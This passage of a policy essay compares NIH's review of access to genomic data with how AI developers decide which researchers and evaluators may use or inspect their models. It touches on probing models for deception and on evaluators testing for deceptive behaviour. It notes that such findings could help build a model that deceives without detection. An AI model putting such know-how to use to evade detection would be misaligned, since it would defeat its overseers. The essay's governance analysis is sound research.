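The application would need few changes. The research use statement could specify which parts of the model the professor wants to examine, how many prompts the work would need, and in what form the results would leave the developer's computers. A developer could copy dbGaP's rule that applicants must hold a senior post. Whatever eligibility rule it chooses, it should state the rule clearly, because *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a vague requirement for "qualified researchers" favours applicants with more resources.

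Next, dbGaP would require the university's signing official to approve the request and accept responsibility for it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes through which AI companies and other providers give academics access to AI models or computing power. Between five and seven of them, depending on how one reads their terms, did not specify who was liable for the use. Lavinda also describes a US university that had given no substantive answer 18 days after a researcher asked for permission to use an AI workspace that a provider had already awarded. Requiring a signature before review would avoid that situation but make the wait at the start longer.

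The comparison with NIH fails once the request reaches the committee. NIH's reviewers would check a request against the data use limitation, but the professor's request has no equivalent limitation, because nobody outside the company has said whether research on deception is allowed.

The board would have to come up with its own tests. It could ask whether the activations would reveal the weights, a technical question that engineers can investigate, and whether the findings would help someone build a model that deceives without being caught, on which reasonable reviewers might disagree. It should not consider whether evidence of deception would embarrass the company. But if the company refused access for that reason, it could cite either of the other concerns, and the professor would have no written rule to use in challenging the refusal.

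A company could write such a rule in advance. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) criticised companies' access decisions as ad hoc and opaque, and proposed that each company publish a policy on which groups get which kinds of access, and under what conditions. For example, a policy might let university researchers train probes for safety research as long as the activations stay on the company's computers. The board could then check the professor's request almost as mechanically as an NIH committee would. But the company could change its rule after reading the request, whereas NIH cannot change what participants agreed to, so the policy would protect the professor only if someone outside the company could enforce it.

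If the board approved the request, the developer would keep the model's files, whereas dbGaP sends files to researchers. The developer could run the professor's code on its own computers or offer tools for inspecting the model through an API. For work that needs fuller access, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) suggests a secure research environment on the developer's premises. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations, so the developer could return only the finished probe and its accuracy. That would protect the weights, but the professor couldn't tell from the accuracy alone whether the probe had detected deception or something trivial, such as the length of the answers.

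At the end of the project, the developer could close the professor's account, and the professor would have no copy of the model to destroy. Replication would be harder than with genomic data, because another laboratory can request the same dataset years later but cannot repeat the deception study if the developer has retired the model. Bucknall and Trager therefore wanted companies to keep old versions available to researchers.

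## How access to restricted AI models is reviewed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 NIH told researchers that it treats generative AI models trained on controlled-access data as derivatives of that data, so its rules on sharing the data also cover the models. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so someone who queries it might recover a participant's genetic record or work out that a particular person was in the study.

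Researchers may still train a generative model on controlled-access data if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they must give it up when they close out the project, so they have to keep renewing the project to keep using the model. They also may not paste the data into a public chatbot, because that would share the data with an outside company.

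NIH's data access committees already decide who may use some AI models. An outside scientist who wants to test a published model trained on dbGaP data needs NIH's approval before getting a copy from its makers. Anyone NIH turns down can resubmit, as with other dbGaP requests.

The rule treats a model that reproduces nothing from its training data the same as one that leaks whole records. NIH called the rule a pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) and asked for comments by July 16, 2025 on how much such models leak and which techniques could prevent it. NIH promised guidance but doesn't appear to have issued any, and the pause still seems to be in force.

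NIH is considering a more flexible rule for a related tool, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel of other people's genomes. Users upload their data and get back encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. Researchers currently may not build their own servers from controlled-access data. In its December 2025 draft, NIH asked whether to allow this if the server resists known attacks, meets NIH's security standards, and is funded or operated by a federal agency. Imputation servers provide structured access in Shevlane's sense, because people use a tool made from the genomes without receiving the genomes. NIH could treat generative models the same way, but it has not proposed to.

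### Four levels of risk for biological tools

NIH's rule protects the people whose data went into a model. Some biological models also put other people at risk, because they could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a way to decide who may use these models. The paper was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, and it uses "managed access" to mean that only validated users can reach tools that could be misused.

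The framework has four risk levels. At each level, the requirements depend on whether users download the whole model or only send it requests through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of proteins or genomes from many species, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
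| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The developer establishes that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and looking for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user needs a reason for access, the developer checks their identity more closely, for example through a video call or a government ID. The developer also looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. Only users who want to download a level 4 model have to prove that their project exists. The developer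 may ask them for grant documents or evidence of institutional support, or contact a second person at the institution who knows the plans.

dbGaP works almost the other way round. Every applicant has to describe a project, even for a dataset that poses little risk, because participants consented to some uses and not others. Nobody has consented to particular uses of a protein model, so Carter and Butchello mostly want to know who the user is. Where they do check the project, though, they check it harder than NIH does. An applicant like Pesta, who gave NIH a false purpose, might have to produce a funding document or a colleague to back up the story. Even so, companies that make DNA to order are stricter with their riskiest orders, for which they often want a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

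API users face lighter checks because the host can monitor their use. The host can flag an unusual number of queries, screen for requests involving dangerous pathogens and refuse to answer. But Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped. This matters most at level 4, where API users never have to prove that a project exists. A dangerous design is just as dangerous if it came from an API, and the user still has it after the host closes the account.

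The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, makes all these decisions and usually also judges how risky the tool is. Carter and Butchello want the criteria to be transparent and consistently applied, but they provide no appeal for an applicant who disagrees with a decision.

### What the checks cost, and whom they keep out

Carter and Butchello began with six interviews with developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, then interviewed 15 more people and held a workshop. Their report is therefore better evidence of what running such a scheme involves than of what happens to people it turns away.

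Small organisations complained about the cost of cloud hosting and of lawyers to draft licences, and expected to spend staff time on each user. US national laboratories, which already have computers, lawyers and vetting procedures, expected little trouble. High staff turnover at an institution could make even the simple registration at level 2 hard to maintain, a problem that EGA's depositor-run committees also face.

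A shared platform could do the checking for many developers, but it would be expensive and not everyone would trust it. Some foreign users might struggle to take part if the US government ran it. One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

The usual signs of legitimacy also put people at newer or poorer institutions at a disadvantage, particularly in the Global South. dbGaP has a stronger form of this bias, since it excludes anyone without an institution to sign for them. Carter and Butchello would let applicants offer a reasonable explanation in place of the usual credentials, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge it. Judging these explanations fairly takes staff time, which small developers have the least of. Hosting also helps,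 because a laboratory that can't afford the computers to run a model may still be able to use it through an API.

### Controlling the data before anyone trains a model

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of the data used to train them. If so, controlling the data may be easier than controlling the tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. They range from Level 0, which covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, to Level 4, which covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

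Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on sequences from human viruses. This improvement supports the proposal, but also shows that anyone with both the weights and the missing data can undo the omission.

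For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues borrow the trusted research environment from health research. In systems such as England's OpenSAFELY, approved users send their code to the secured data, and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, much as NIH stops researchers from keeping models built on participants' genomes. These environments work well for health records, but nobody has shown that they can handle training very large models.

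### Access for outside evaluators

Developers of frontier models also let some outside organisations test their models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on companies that sign it to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. Appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative".

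Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they believe correspond to those three standards:

- **AL1:** Evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** Evaluators also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output, and get substantial information about the model. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
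- **AL3:** Evaluators can examine the model's activations and train it further, and get comprehensive information. This might suit a very large advance, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the results.

The match with the EU code is their interpretation and does not bind a regulator, but it would give evaluators and companies something more definite to argue about than the word "appropriate".

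The length of access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. dbGaP users may wait months for approval but can then use the data for up to a year. An evaluator with a few days has little chance to fix and rerun a faulty test, and so may miss a dangerous capability.

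The three levels describe what an evaluator gets, but not who should qualify as one. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addressed more of the practical arrangements through a task force of evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that access decisions "remain ad hoc" and that no shared international standard exists. They recommend that the field agree on a common set of access levels, perhaps those of Charnock and colleagues, and specify the level each kind of evaluation needs. They also want shared rules for granting, monitoring and ending access, and a system for learning from security incidents.

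Many of their detailed measures would be familiar to a dbGaP user. Evaluators should ask only for the access they need and report breaches, and their credentials should expire automatically when the work ends. Other measures are specific to AI. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and contracts could protect good-faith researchers from liability.

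These measures would make access safer and more uniform, which might lead developers to grant more of it. But Hurel and colleagues do not recommend that anyone outside the company decide who gets access, or that rejected evaluators be able to appeal. They suggest only that regulators might join the discussions. Google funded the project, although the task force also included independent evaluators, who would gain from a stronger right to access.

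### What OpenAI and Google offer researchers

Most researchers are not invited to evaluate a model before release and have to apply to a company's own programme. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which supports work on subjects such as alignment, fairness and misuse, gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of API credits. They must use the credits within 12 months and can't renew them. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, only non-profits and people with an active affiliation to a research organisation are eligible.

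The credits work only on models that are already public. OpenAI lists interpretability among the subjects it wants to support, but Bucknall and Trager found that an ordinary API is little use for most interpretability work.

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive after a decision. Someone who just misses a review could therefore wait about four months. Many dbGaP users reported waiting that long in 2014, but for genomic data, which is much more sensitive. OpenAI mentions no outside reviewers and publishes no approval rate for the programme. It lets researchers appeal if it suspends their account by mistake, but describes no appeal for rejected applications.

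OpenAI has also let safety researchers apply to use o3-mini and other models before release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and allowed OpenAI to read their prompts and end their access. OpenAI's safety fellowship pays outside researchers a stipend but gives them no access to the company's internal systems. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hurel and colleagues describe, OpenAI vets security researchers and then lets them use more permissive models for defensive work.

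OpenAI has a similar scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. In May 2026 it opened the model to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). In October OpenAI added a plan for academic laboratories, which apply as a group (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The plan provides up to 30 free seats for 12 months but at first no API access, Sina Finance (2026) reported. Without an API, a laboratory would find it hard to run the thousands of automated prompts that a systematic study of the model might need.

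The largest programme gives scientists ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, for up to 65,000 seats. It had 10,000 seats, about 15% of that maximum, and allocated them by lottery among eligible applicants. It switched to first come, first served for the next 50,000 grants, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

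Unlike sharing a dataset, running a model takes computing power for every user, so a company that offers free access has to limit how many people get it. One advantage of a lottery over a panel of reviewers is that the company can't use it to pass over an eligible critic. A lottery would be a poor way to grant access to a model's internals, unless someone had first checked that everyone in the draw could be trusted with that access.

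Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, online. Carter and Butchello note that people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can also download the model's weights. This is closer to dbGaP's practice of giving researchers copies of data than anything OpenAI's programmes offer. But AlphaFold 3 is a specialised scientific tool, and a company may be much less willing to share the weights of its main commercial model.

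### Should developers decide alone?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know what each kind of access could reveal. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities, which look harmless, to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A board of outside academics might not anticipate that risk. People may also blame or sue the developer if an evaluator uses a model without its usual safeguards to plan a cyberattack, so developers have reason to choose evaluators carefully. Developers can also decide quickly because they don't have to brief outsiders on confidential details first, though OpenAI's quarterly reviews suggest that they don't always do so.

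The company then chooses who studies its own product. It can reject a critic without giving a reason, and the public will see only the work of those it let in. Researchers who hope for access to the next model may also avoid awkward questions about the current one. These problems can arise even when the company acts in good faith. Hurel and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots, and a developer that picks evaluators who think like its own staff will probably keep them.

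The developer's technical knowledge is a good reason to let it advise on which kinds of access are safe, and perhaps refuse the most dangerous ones, but a much weaker reason to let it judge whether a study of its model is worth doing. Liability is not a decisive reason to give the developer that role either, because a contract can divide liability between the company and the researcher's university, which already co-signs requests to dbGaP.

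Microsoft has shown that a company can involve outsiders in controlling access. Its researchers tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use, and some of the resulting data and tools could have helped people evade it. Microsoft worked with a separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to arrange tiered access to these materials. However, they came from a single study, and Microsoft gave up far less by sharing control over them than a developer would by sharing control over a frontier model.
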